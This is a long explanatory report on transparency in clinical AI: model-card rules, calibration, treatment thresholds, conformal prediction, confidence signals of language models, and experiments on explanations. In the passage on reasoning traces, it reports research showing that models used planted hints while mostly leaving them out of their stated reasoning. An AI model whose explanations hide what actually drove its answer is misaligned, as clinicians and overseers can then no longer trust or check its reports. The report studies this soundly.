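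How often someone needs a model card depends on their role. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed removing the model cards, and that some argued the real readers were the hospital teams responsible for governance, purchasing and safety. Craige made a similar point about disclosures in general in The Regulatory Review. Such teams might read a card closely when they choose a tool and again when the developer updates it. For example, if a hospital's sepsis tool raises 20,000 alerts a year and each of the eight members of its AI committee opens the card twice, the card is opened 16 times, or once for every 1,250 alerts. The developer would report that users almost never open the card, even though everyone who decided whether to keep the tool had read it. If the committee received the card as an email attachment, the developer would count no openings.

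The commenters' reply is a good answer to the claim that nobody uses the cards, but it is partly an after-the-fact justification. The 2023 announcement named clinical users, so ONC judged the rule by the readers it had originally chosen. The reply also supports mandatory disclosure better than it supports the form HTI-1 gave it. If committees are the readers, the government could have required developers to give each customer a document, which would be simpler than building 31 fields into the software for every clinician to see.

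It is also unclear how many committees read the cards. The commenters who described the committees as the real readers had an interest in the outcome, as did the developers. The requirement had been in force for almost 22 months by the time of the final rule, long enough for a hospital association to survey its members. Such a survey would have been the most direct answer to ONC.

### Whether reading them would change decisions

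ONC's complaint about undemonstrated utility applies most strongly to the premise that using a card leads to better decisions. A committee can read that a model has a sensitivity of 80% and buy it anyway, because every competitor has a similar figure or because it comes free with the record system. In a simple test, researchers could give purchasing committees descriptions of several tools, include cards for only some of the committees, and see whether those committees more often reject the tools that later perform badly on their own patients.

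Records of a tool in use can contain facts that a model card would not. Nonalgorithmic gives an example from WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states in which companies use AI to help decide on prior authorization. In October 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, released records of the pilot it had obtained through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human clinical review raised the share to 84%. Reviewers therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI hadn't approved. Some of these reversals may have followed new documents from the doctor, so they may not all be software errors.

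The post uses the case to argue for disclosure, because the companies earn part of their pay from the savings on denied requests, and the source attributes included who funded a tool. Disclosing the funding would have given a hospital reason to look harder at the denials. But the 58% figure came from government records of outcomes, so a model card written before the pilot began couldn't have included it.

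Mandatory cards may also be useful even if clinicians never read them, because they can prompt developers to do more testing. A developer that has to fill in a field for outside validation may carry out the validation, because an empty field looks bad to a customer who might check. Counting readers therefore isn't enough to judge whether HTI-1 was worthwhile.

A developer that looks for ways its sepsis alert could fail, and fixes them, protects patients even if it publishes nothing. Evidence that clinicians ignore model cards is therefore not a reason to remove the duty to manage risks. ONC has to justify removing it by its cost and by the claim that other rules already cover the same risks.

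### Other rules on the same tools

The claim of overlap has some merit for software that the FDA reviews, because entering the same facts in another form for ONC adds little safety if a company already documents the device for the FDA. But Nonalgorithmic concludes that the nondiscrimination rule is the only federal rule left for tools that the FDA doesn't review.

That rule, issued under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, applies to hospitals, insurers and others that receive federal health funding. They must make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision-support tools use inputs such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. HTI-1 had required developers to disclose whether a predictive tool used several of these inputs. After the repeal, hospitals must still follow the nondiscrimination rule, but they lose a standard source of the information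 they need to do so. The rule covers only discrimination, so a hospital could comply while using a tool that is equally inaccurate for everyone.

State law can make similar demands. In a January 2025 legal advisory, California's attorney general told health care organisations they should ensure that AI systems are safe and lawful through testing, validation and audits. A hospital can do some of this with data from its own patients, but that won't show which data the developer used to train the model.

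### Who does the checking now

TechTarget reports that the American Hospital Association supported the general aim of simplifying certification but asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements unchanged. According to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), the main objection from hospitals and clinicians was that without standard disclosures they would have to vet AI themselves.

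Their concern is partly about duplicated work. If 300 hospitals each spend ten hours getting the same facts from the same developer, they spend 3,000 hours in total, while the developer might have written one card for all of them in 100. Large hospital groups can require a card before they buy, but a small rural hospital may lack both the staff to ask the right questions and the bargaining power to get answers.

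Software developers also have a serious case, because a company that supplies 20 predictive tools has to maintain 620 source attributes and check them again whenever a model changes. If few customers use the attributes, the company might do more good by using that time to work on the tools themselves. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of record software, welcomed the final rule as positive for both developers and health care providers, though its general statement did not single out the model cards.

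The government estimates that the whole rule will save about $1.55 billion, but hospitals probably won't see those savings as lower prices. According to Legal 500, ONC assumes that developers will invest the savings in innovation instead of charging customers less. ONC told commenters that current prices probably already include the functions it was removing from certification, and that if developers kept charging for a particular function, customers might at least see its price separately. A hospital could therefore pay the same for its record system and pay extra for a model card that used to be included.

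As a replacement, Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and to require them again with every update. The list is still useful because hospitals can refer to it instead of writing their own. Contracts can also cover tools that HTI-1 didn't, such as the clot detector. But each customer may negotiate a different set of facts, which would make products harder to compare.

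ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in later rules, including the next one, HTI-6. Legal 500 said the government might propose HTI-6 before the end of 2026, but that it was unclear whether the rule would contain any new transparency requirement.

### Article 13 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has a law that addresses the organisation using the system directly. Article 13 of the AI Act applies to *high-risk* systems, which include most AI medical devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must design it so that *deployers*, the organisations that use it, can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover:

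- the system's purpose
- its accuracy and the conditions that could affect it
- known risks
- where appropriate, its performance for specific groups of patients
- the input data it needs
- how people should oversee it

Much of this matches the American source attributes. The main difference is that Article 13 is written for deployers, so it hasn't necessarily failed if clinicians rarely open the instructions at the bedside. A hospital's safety team could use them to decide which patients the tool suits and train staff accordingly.

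The duties don't apply yet. The AI Act originally set August 2026 for the high-risk uses on its own list, such as software that triages emergency patients, and August 2027 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as a medical device that detects clots. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission separately proposed that the high-risk duties should no longer apply directly to medical devices, and that the Commission should introduce them through device law where needed.

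Under Article 13, as under HTI-1, the information goes only to the organisation that deploys the system. A family doctor who receives a letter containing an AI finding isn't a deployer, so the provider doesn't have to give her instructions.

### When the next user is a program

Model cards and source attributes consist mostly of prose for people to read. A program could use a few of their entries if they were in coded fields, with the same codes as the patient record. For example, if the detector's card gave its population as patients aged 18 or over, the record system could compare that with each patient's date of birth and hold back results for younger patients. The check takes a fraction of a second and could run on every output, so it wouldn't depend on busy clinicians opening the card.

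A language model can read a card written in prose, but it has the same difficulty as a human reader in applying general facts to one case. In the running example, the ordering agent might read that the detector has a specificity of 95% and conclude that its finding is 95% likely to be right. For routine scans with a prevalence of 0.6%, that probability was below 10%. The agent would also need the prevalence, which isn't on the card because it depends on the hospital and the reason for the scan.

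The card an agent opens may also describe a different version of the model from the one that analysed the scan. The summarising model in the example works months after the scan, and by then the developer may have replaced the detector's model and updated the card. Linking each output to the card for the version that produced it would avoid this, provided that the developer keeps the old cards available.

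In the introduction to the final rule, ONC looks forward to AI programs that combine FHIR with newer standards such as the Model Context Protocol, a common way of supplying data to language models. If that happens, programs will make up more of the users who act on predictive scores. These programs could apply a coded model card to every score they receive, but from 28 December 2026 the certification programme no longer requires developers to supply the information that such a card would contain.

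## Uncertainty and how it is stated

A clinician or AI system making a decision about one patient needs to know how likely a particular output is to be right, which a model card can't show. Developers can express this likelihood as a probability, a range, a list of possible diagnoses or a refusal to answer, and the choice affects which decisions the output can support.

### Calibration

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A model is perfectly calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives a probability p, a share p have the condition:

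P(condition | stated probability = p) = p

For the clot detector in the running example, 62 of every 100 scans with a score of 0.62 should show a clot. If only 40 do, the detector is overconfident at that score. Few scans have a score of exactly 0.62, so researchers usually group scans with similar scores, such as those from 0.60 to 0.70, and compare the average score in each group with the share of scans that show a clot. The average gap across the groups is called the calibration error.

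A model can be calibrated without being accurate. If 10% of patients have a clot, a model that gives every patient a probability of 0.10 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish patients who have a clot from those who don't. The usual measure of how well a model does this is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Halving all of a calibrated model's probabilities would make them too low but wouldn't change its AUROC, because the patients would stay in the same order.

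Calibration can also fail when a model is used on different patients. Suppose the detector is calibrated for patients whose doctors suspect a clot, 10% of whom have one. A score of 0.62 then raises the odds of a clot from 1 to 9 to about 1.6 to 1, nearly a fifteenfold increase. If the same appearance on a routine scan raises the odds by the same factor, but only 0.6% of these patients have a clot, the true probability is about 8%, while the screen still shows 0.62. A hospital therefore needs to check calibration on its own patients. *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for the Clinical Assessment of Otitis Media*, a review of AI for ear infections, recommends that any study of a model that gives probabilities compare them with what happened to the patients.

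How confident a text sounds is a poor guide to either property. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, participants described language models that sounded very certain and revealed their limits only when challenged. Most participants said the models made them feel less uncertain, usually by confirming what they already thought, but one called this "a false sense of security".

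### The treatment threshold

A downstream user needs a probability because the right action depends on what is at stake as well as on how likely the disease is. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H the harm of treating one who doesn't, measured on the same scale. If the probability of disease is p, treatment brings an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. It is worthwhile when

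p × B > (1 − p) × H, or p > H / (H + B)

The value H / (H + B) is the *treatment threshold*. The table applies it to two hypothetical patients with the same score of 0.62, for whom the ordering agent is considering an anticoagulant.

| | Low risk of bleeding | Recent bleeding in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to benefit | 1 to 4 | 2 to 1 |
| Treatment threshold | 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.20 | 2 / (2 + 1) = 0.67 |
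| Net effect of treating 100 such patients | 62 × 4 − 38 × 1 = +210 | 62 × 1 − 38 × 2 = −14 |
| Better choice at 0.62 | Treat | Don't treat |

The detector's flag can't support both decisions because it appears at any score above 0.50, which is the correct treatment threshold only if harm and benefit are equal. For patients with a low risk of bleeding, a flag is enough to justify treatment, but a patient with a score of 0.30 would also benefit and would not be flagged. For patients with recent bleeding in the brain, treatment is justified only above 0.67, and the flag doesn't show whether the score is that high.

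The calculation depends on the probability being well calibrated. If the scan was routine and the true probability is 8%, that is below the threshold even for the patient with a low risk of bleeding, and the agent would propose a drug that does more harm than good on average.

A doctor who sees a score of 0.62 would normally order another test instead of choosing between treatment and nothing. The same reasoning then gives two thresholds, one above which a test is worthwhile and a higher one above which treatment can start without it. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) mentions this use of calibrated outputs, with cut-offs for immediate action, further tests or monitoring. Other users of the score have their own thresholds. For example, moving a scan up a radiologist's queue has so little downside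 that it may be worthwhile at 0.05. The detector's developer cannot choose a single cut-off that suits all these users, but a program that receives the probability can apply its own.

### Intervals, abstention and warnings about unfamiliar cases

The score of 0.62 is an estimate, and a developer can give an interval around it, such as 0.50 to 0.74, for example by running the scan through many slightly different versions of the model and recording how much the scores vary. The interval mainly helps a user decide whether to look for more information. If the treatment threshold is 0.20, the whole interval lies above it, so a better estimate is unlikely to change the decision. A threshold of 0.67 lies inside the interval, so a better estimate could easily change the decision and a second scan is worth more.

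A system can also *abstain*, or give no answer, when its uncertainty is too high. Many clinical products don't do this. *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* quotes a radiologist as saying, "The software will never say that it doesn't know."

Palacios, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LLM Reasoning in Pediatric Diabetes Outcome Prediction from Multimodal Medical Records*, measured the effect of abstention in a system that uses a language model to predict complications and other outcomes in young people with diabetes. When the system declined to score the 40% of patients with type 2 diabetes about whom it was least confident, its AUROC for the rest rose from 0.767 to 0.825. That is a clear improvement, but someone still had to assess the patients it did not score. Publishing the AUROC of 0.825 without the share of patients left unscored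 would be misleading, which is why the review of ear infections also recommends that researchers report how often a model's output is uncertain.

Downstream programs must be able to distinguish both abstentions and unanalysed scans from negative results. A program that treated abstentions as negative would be wrong most often about the patients who were hardest for the detector to classify.

Abstention works only if the model's confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong. Often it doesn't fall on *out-of-distribution* cases, which are unlike the data the model learned from. A detector trained on adults may give a child's scan a score of 0.97. Abu Ahmad, Abdulla and colleagues (2025) write in *NFDI4DS Shared Tasks for Scholarly Document Processing* that clinical decision support models are frequently overconfident on outliers and shifted data. A separate check can compare each input with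 the training data and warn the user if the input looks unusual. Unlike an age limit taken from a model card, this check may catch differences that nobody thought to write down. A warning doesn't show that the output is wrong, and the model can still misread a scan that raises no warning. Abu Ahmad and colleagues found no adequate standard test of how well clinical models estimate the limits of their own knowledge, and announced a research competition to provide one.

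### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers, built so that the set contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. In the most common version, the developer works as follows:

1. Train the model on one group of patients.
2. Run it on a separate group, the calibration set, and record the probability it gives to the true answer for each patient.
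3. Choose a cut-off low enough that about 90% of those true answers reach it.
4. For each new patient, include every answer whose probability reaches the cut-off.

Suppose the cut-off for the clot detector is 0.30. A scan with a score of 0.85 gets the set {clot}, because "no clot" has a probability of only 0.15. A scan with a score of 0.62 gets {clot, no clot}, because both answers reach 0.30. A larger set means greater uncertainty.

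The method's guarantee holds for any model, even a poor one, provided that new patients resemble those in the calibration set. It is most useful when there are many possible diagnoses. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) applied it to classifying cancers. When the model's top choice was wrong, the set still contained the right answer 79.7% of the time. For one patient with breast cancer, the set contained three subtypes that differed in HER2, a protein that affects the choice of drugs, which suggested that further laboratory tests were needed. However, a set that listed every subtype would always contain the right one, so the 79.7% means little without the size of the sets.

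The guarantee also holds only on average, so the sets can be much less reliable for some groups of patients. Here is how 90% coverage might break down among 1,000 patients.

| Patients | Number | Sets that contain the true answer | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cases | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| All others | 900 | 840 | 93.3% |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

A hospital might use a second program only for difficult scans. If that program receives just the 100 hard cases, four in ten of the prediction sets passed to it will lack the true answer, even though the method that produced them has a valid 90% guarantee. Hospitals select patients this way in many handoffs, because they tend to pass on cases that are suspicious, unclear or severe. The second program's developer would have to recalibrate the sets on the cases the program receives.

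Readers can easily mistake the average for a statement about one patient. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) says that a set {B, D} at the 95% level means the disease is B or D "with 95% probability". That is true of patients in general, but in the table above, the corresponding probability for a patient known to be a hard case would be 60% instead of 90%.

The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets, as Kladny and colleagues point out. In effect, it assumes that the developer draws a new set for each patient, whereas a hospital usually calibrates once and uses the result for many patients. With ten calibration patients and a 90% target, the cut-off has to be the lowest of the ten recorded probabilities. Coverage then falls below 85% if all ten come from the easiest 85% of patients, which has a probability of 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. In an experiment on images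 of colon tissue, Kladny and colleagues found coverage below 85% for 19% of calibration sets of ten. The problem disappeared with sets of 200, but a hospital may not have 200 confirmed cases of a rare disease.

A user also can't compare a set with a treatment threshold. At a cut-off of 0.30, the detector gives the set {clot, no clot} for every score from 0.30 to 0.70, but a patient with a treatment threshold of 0.67 needs treatment at 0.69 and not at 0.31. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) compares sets with calibrated probabilities using decision theory and notes that it is still unclear how sets affect human decisions compared with other displays. A calibrated probability is more useful to the next user for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a clot is present, while a set is better for prompting further tests when several diagnoses remain possible.

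### How sure a language model is

The detector computes a score as part of its normal work. A language model that drafts a report or suggests a diagnosis produces text, and researchers have to derive a confidence from it. They mainly use three signals:

- *Stated confidence* is a figure the model gives when asked how sure it is. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) also tried asking for three guesses with a probability for each, and for a verbal term that the researchers converted to a number.
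- *Token probability* comes from the way the model writes. It produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the confidence in answer B.
- *Agreement across samples* is how often the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. If eight of ten replies are "pulmonary embolism", the confidence is 0.8.

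Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, gave nine models 2,522 questions from the United States medical licensing examination and compared the models' stated confidence with their token probabilities. Stated confidence was nearly always above 80%, even when the answer was wrong, and was a poor guide to which answers were right (AUROCs from 0.51 to 0.70). Token probability was a better guide for every model (AUROCs from 0.71 to 0.87).

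GPT-4o gave the best result, which shows that token probabilities can be informative without being calibrated. The probability cut-off that best separated its right answers from its wrong ones rounds to 100%. Answers above the cut-off were right 98% of the time, compared with 66% for those below it. A program could use the cut-off to choose which answers a person should check, but it would badly overestimate their accuracy if it treated a token probability of 99% as a 99% chance of being right.

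Token probability measures confidence better on exam questions with lettered answers than in free text, because each lettered answer is a single token. In free text, a model might begin the same diagnosis with "pulmonary embolism", "PE" or "a clot in the lung". If these have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the model gives the diagnosis a probability of 0.9, but the words it writes have a probability of at most 0.4. Some methods deal with this by sampling many answers and grouping those with the same meaning.

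Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, tested 27 methods of estimating a model's confidence in open-ended diagnosis, using 583 cases from three datasets. They revealed each case in stages, from a single exchange or sentence up to the complete information, and checked whether confidence rose along with accuracy. No type of method was consistently best. Some forms of stated confidence did better on two datasets of doctor–patient dialogues, but on cases adapted from licensing questions they did markedly worse than token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers.

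Ren and colleagues think part of the difficulty is that a diagnosis can fit everything the patient has said and still be premature. In their example, a patient reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and the model is 98% confident of appendicitis before the patient mentions watery diarrhoea. Examination questions normally include all the facts needed to answer them, so a test based only on such questions can't detect this kind of overconfidence.

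MedConf retrieves the typical symptoms of the proposed disease and checks which ones the patient has, which ones conflict with the diagnosis and which nobody has asked about. It then combines these findings into a confidence score. On one of the dialogue sets, its AUROC was 0.129 higher than the average of 27 existing methods. The approach is promising because it also gives the next user a list of questions to ask. But the evidence so far comes from its inventors, and a comparison with the average doesn't show whether MedConf beats the best existing method.

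Research outside medicine is just as divided. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) describes earlier studies that variously favoured stated confidence, token probability and agreement, and shows that which one appears best can depend on how researchers measure it, even for the same answers. Developers can also train models to be better calibrated. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), training reduced the calibration error from 17.6 to 9.7 points on questions like those used in the training, and from 30.5 to 18.2 points on other kinds. Confidence was measured as the average stated confidence of the replies that agreed on an answer. Even after training, the error was nearly twice as large on the other kinds of questions, so a hospital should not rely on calibration results from another type of question.

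The uncertainty signals a hospital can use often depend on its access to the model. Of the 27 methods that Ren and colleagues tested, 16 need data from inside the model. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and Gemini models because their developers did not supply token probabilities at the time. Sampling works with any model, but ten samples cost about ten times as much as one. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) notes that token probabilities also become less reliable after the training developers commonly use to make models follow human preferences. A downstream program that receives only the finished text can't recover any of these signals. It could use its own model to rate how plausible the text is, but the rating would reflect that model's confidence rather than the confidence of the model that received the patient's data.

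### Experiments with clinicians

Few experiments have tested whether clinicians make better decisions when they can see how uncertain a system is. The experiments are small, and their results are mixed.

*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 30 American pharmacists. The pharmacists compared a photograph of the pills in a bottle with a reference image, then accepted or rejected the bottle. Each did this 100 times with AI help and 100 times without. Half saw only the AI's verdict on whether features such as colour and shape matched. The other half also saw a histogram of the probabilities from 50 runs of the model on the same image. The researchers chose images so that the AI's advice was right only 79% of the time, compared with its normal 98%, to see how people responded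 to errors.

The table gives the share of correct decisions.

| Situation | Trials per pharmacist with AI | No AI | AI without probabilities | AI with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI advises rejecting it | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI advises accepting it | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, AI advises accepting it | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI advises rejecting it | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
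| All trials | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Overall, the pharmacists who saw probabilities were slightly less accurate than those who didn't. They did better in three of the four situations, but those gains were smaller than their losses in the most common one, where they more often rejected correct drugs that the AI had approved. Lester and colleagues suggest that the histogram made them more cautious by reminding them that the AI could be wrong.

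The paper also concludes that showing probabilities protected patients when the AI advised accepting a wrong drug. That conclusion rests on two trials for each of 15 pharmacists, with 25 of 30 decisions correct (83.3%) when probabilities were shown and 23 of 30 (76.7%) when they were not. A difference of two decisions is far too small to support the claim. There is better evidence of a safety benefit in the cases where the AI also caught the wrong drug, since pharmacists who saw probabilities caught about 317 of those 330 errors, against 303 for those who did not.

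Whether that benefit is worth the extra caution depends on how common errors are. Suppose that 15 of every 1,000 prescriptions contain the wrong drug and the AI is right 98.5% of the time. If pharmacists behaved as they did in the trial, those who saw probabilities would miss about 0.6 wrong drugs instead of 1.3, but would reject about 59 correct ones instead of 11. They would make roughly 75 more unnecessary checks for each additional error they caught. A pharmacy could reasonably accept that, since a check takes little time and a wrong drug can kill. But pharmacists might trust a more accurate AI more, which would change these figures.

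The pharmacists with the histogram also decided faster, by 0.3 to 1.9 seconds depending on the situation. The other group was about seven years older on average, so the display may not be the reason.

*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) reports a study of 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, who classified ultrasound images of the breast as healthy, benign or malignant. The AI was 81% accurate. The clinicians first worked alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, then with its probabilities as well, and finally with two kinds of image marking. When the AI's highest probability was below 90%, they trusted it 0.16 points less on the rating scale than when they saw no probability, agreed with it less and took longer.

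According to the abstract, high confidence scores substantially increased trust and led to overreliance. The results don't support the claim about trust, because the increase was 0.10 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.169). The evidence for lower accuracy is also doubtful. The paper reports a drop of 0.015 at high confidence as significant and a much larger drop of 0.087 at low confidence as not significant, which is hard to reconcile given the other figures. All the clinicians went through the stages in the same order, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. Images on which a model has low confidence are probably harder for people too, which could by itself explain why the clinicians took longer.

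Neither experiment shows that displaying probabilities makes clinicians more accurate overall. A more informative trial would randomise the display for each case, use a calibrated model with its normal error rate, and record whether clinicians overrule the AI more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

### What radiologists ask for

Radiologists want to see uncertainty. *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026) reports interviews with 11 radiologists in Thailand who used AI for chest X-rays every day, and with 10 AI experts. The radiologists most wanted a heatmap, which colours the suspicious area, and a confidence level for each finding. They also asked how the software calculates the confidence level and which findings it detects well or poorly. One radiologist cared mainly about the heatmap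 and only a little about the confidence level, and several warned against crowded screens.

These wishes are a good guide to what radiologists will look at, but not to what will improve their decisions. The pharmacists' histogram also came from a request by pharmacists to see the probability of each possible drug. The radiologists' question about how the software calculates confidence is especially important, because a reader may take 90% to mean that nine in ten such findings are real when the developer has never checked this. An AI expert in the same study warned that a high confidence score also doesn't guarantee that the heatmap is in the right place.

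The experts also wanted software to show clearly when a finding is borderline. One radiologist suggested either marking ambiguous findings as uncertain or hiding them, for example when the software flags possible tuberculosis without access to the patient's history. Hiding them would keep the screen clear, and a radiologist looking at the X-ray can still notice the abnormality. But a program that receives only the results would treat an X-ray with a hidden finding as normal.

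## Explanations and sources as grounds for an output

A probability of 0.62 can help a clinician decide how far to rely on a finding, but it doesn't let her check the finding. To do that, she needs grounds she can compare with the scan, the patient's record or her own medical knowledge.

### What developers offer as grounds

A *feature attribution* estimates how much each input contributed to a model's output. SHAP, a common method, takes the difference between the model's prediction for a patient and its average prediction, and divides that difference among the inputs. The dialysis service that Liu and colleagues describe shows clinicians SHAP values along with blood pressure trends and fluid removal data.

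Suppose such a model predicts a 10% risk on average, 30% for a patient whose only unusual feature is low blood pressure, 20% for one whose only unusual feature is fast fluid removal, and 60% for a patient with both. SHAP adds the inputs in every possible order and averages each input's effect across those orders.

| Order | Points from blood pressure | Points from fluid removal |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure first | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
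| Fluid removal first | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

The two averages add up to the whole rise from 10% to 60%. A nurse who sees that a low reading added 30 points can check the cuff and measure again. She can't conclude that slower fluid removal would cut the patient's risk by 20 points, because attributions describe the model's behaviour rather than causes. With slower removal, even the model's own prediction would fall by 30 points rather than 20, from 60% to 30%.

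For images, the equivalent is a *heatmap*, which colours the areas that most influenced the result. One method, SmoothGrad, makes many copies of the scan with a little random noise, measures how strongly a small change in each pixel would change the output, and averages the results. An embolism can only be in the lung arteries, so colour outside them can expose an error. If the colour lies on an artery, the radiologist still has to look at the scan, because a clot and a blur from the patient's breathing could produce the same patch of colour.

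A language model can also write a *rationale*, a text that gives reasons for its answer. A rationale for a diagnosis of pulmonary embolism might mention a fast pulse, low oxygen and a recent long flight. Specific claims like these can help a doctor catch an error, because she can check them against the chart and might find, for example, that the patient never took the flight. General statements about embolism don't help with this, because they are just as true when the diagnosis is wrong.

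Finally, a system can link to the evidence itself, such as a note, a laboratory value or a guideline. The user can then check whether the source supports the statement, if the source exists, concerns the right patient and opens quickly enough.

### Faithfulness

An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what the model did. Researchers can test this by changing the inputs. If an explanation cites a fever as the reason for a diagnosis, removing the fever from the input should change the diagnosis or at least the model's confidence in it. Changing a detail that the explanation leaves out should make little difference.

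A faithful explanation can look worse than an unfaithful one. For *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology*, Schopp, Starke and Ienca (2025) interviewed 20 clinicians in Germany and Switzerland about devices that stimulate the nervous system and adjust to the signals they record. One recalled a model that relied on a hormone level, which turned out to be a stand-in for a drug that only very sick patients received. The clinician called the result "complete nonsense". The team could find the flaw because it knew what the model had used. A rationale with sensible textbook reasons would have hidden it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026), a review, says more generally that heatmaps and written rationales can make a system seem more interpretable than it is.

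Language models' explanations often do not reflect how the models reached their answers. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) changed individual facts in medical exam questions, measured which changes affected the answers, and compared the influential facts with those the models' explanations presented as important. Some explanations were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer.

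Many newer models write out a long *reasoning trace* before they answer, but the trace can omit information that influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions on a wide range of subjects. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its trace 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are now old, so these percentages are no guide to current medical products. But the same omission could easily happen in a hospital, where an earlier diagnosis in the chart can act as a hint. A model could copy "pulmonary embolism" from an old summary, then write a rationale about the patient's pulse and oxygen level without mentioning the summary.

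Links to evidence let readers check a statement of fact without knowing how the model produced it. If a summary gives a potassium level of 4.0 and links to a laboratory result of 4.0, the statement is well supported. Links are less useful for a judgement such as a risk score, because no single document can confirm it.

### How an explanation could stop an error

The usual argument for explanations is that they let clinicians reject wrong outputs and keep the right ones. This works on a wrong output only if the explanation is faithful, the model's mistake leaves a visible flaw in it, and the clinician notices the flaw and overrules the output.

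An explanation can fail to stop a wrong output at each of these steps. Suppose that 80% of explanations are faithful, that half of all mistakes leave a flaw in a faithful explanation, that clinicians notice half of these flaws, and that they act on three quarters of those they notice. They would then reject 15 out of 100 wrong outputs because of the explanation.

Explanations can also lead clinicians to reject correct outputs. If the 100 wrong outputs were among 1,000 outputs, and clinicians rejected 2% of the 900 correct ones because the explanation looked odd, they would lose 18 correct answers and gain at most 15.

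A good explanation of a wrong answer can also make the answer harder to reject. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (2026), 17 of 22 participants worried about AI that is wrong but appears certain. A consultant surgeon said that junior doctors usually show signs when they are wrong, such as an uncertain voice, but may not feel able to question a confident AI.

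### Experiments with explanations

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published an early test of the argument in JAMA in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital clinicians, they recruited doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant assessed nine cases for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease. The AI predictions came with explanations for 226 participants and without them for 231. Some predictions came from an ordinary model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased, for example towards pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

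Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model's predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points alone and by 4.4 points with explanations. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that explanations did not mitigate this harm. Accuracy with biased predictions was 2.3 points higher when explanations were added, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

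The explanations made the flaw visible by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The failure therefore came later, when clinicians had to notice the flaw and act on it. The participants were not radiologists, and people who rarely interpret X-rays may not realise that a coloured patch over bone is a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia.

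Specialists do not necessarily gain much from heatmaps either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, reports that clinicians generally rate heatmaps and similar methods well. But in one of the more rigorous studies it covers, 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with AI, and 88.5% with AI and SmoothGrad heatmaps. When the explanations led them to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time. If every change either corrected a wrong answer or replaced a right one with a wrong one, the 0.8-point gain from adding heatmaps means they changed only about two decisions in 100.

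*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) found a larger benefit. Its system explains a skin cancer diagnosis by naming the visible features that dermatologists look for. Among 76 dermatologists, the average of sensitivity and specificity rose from 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone to 82.7% with explanations added (p = 0.013). The explanations may have worked better because a dermatologist can look for a named feature on the skin. But while 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

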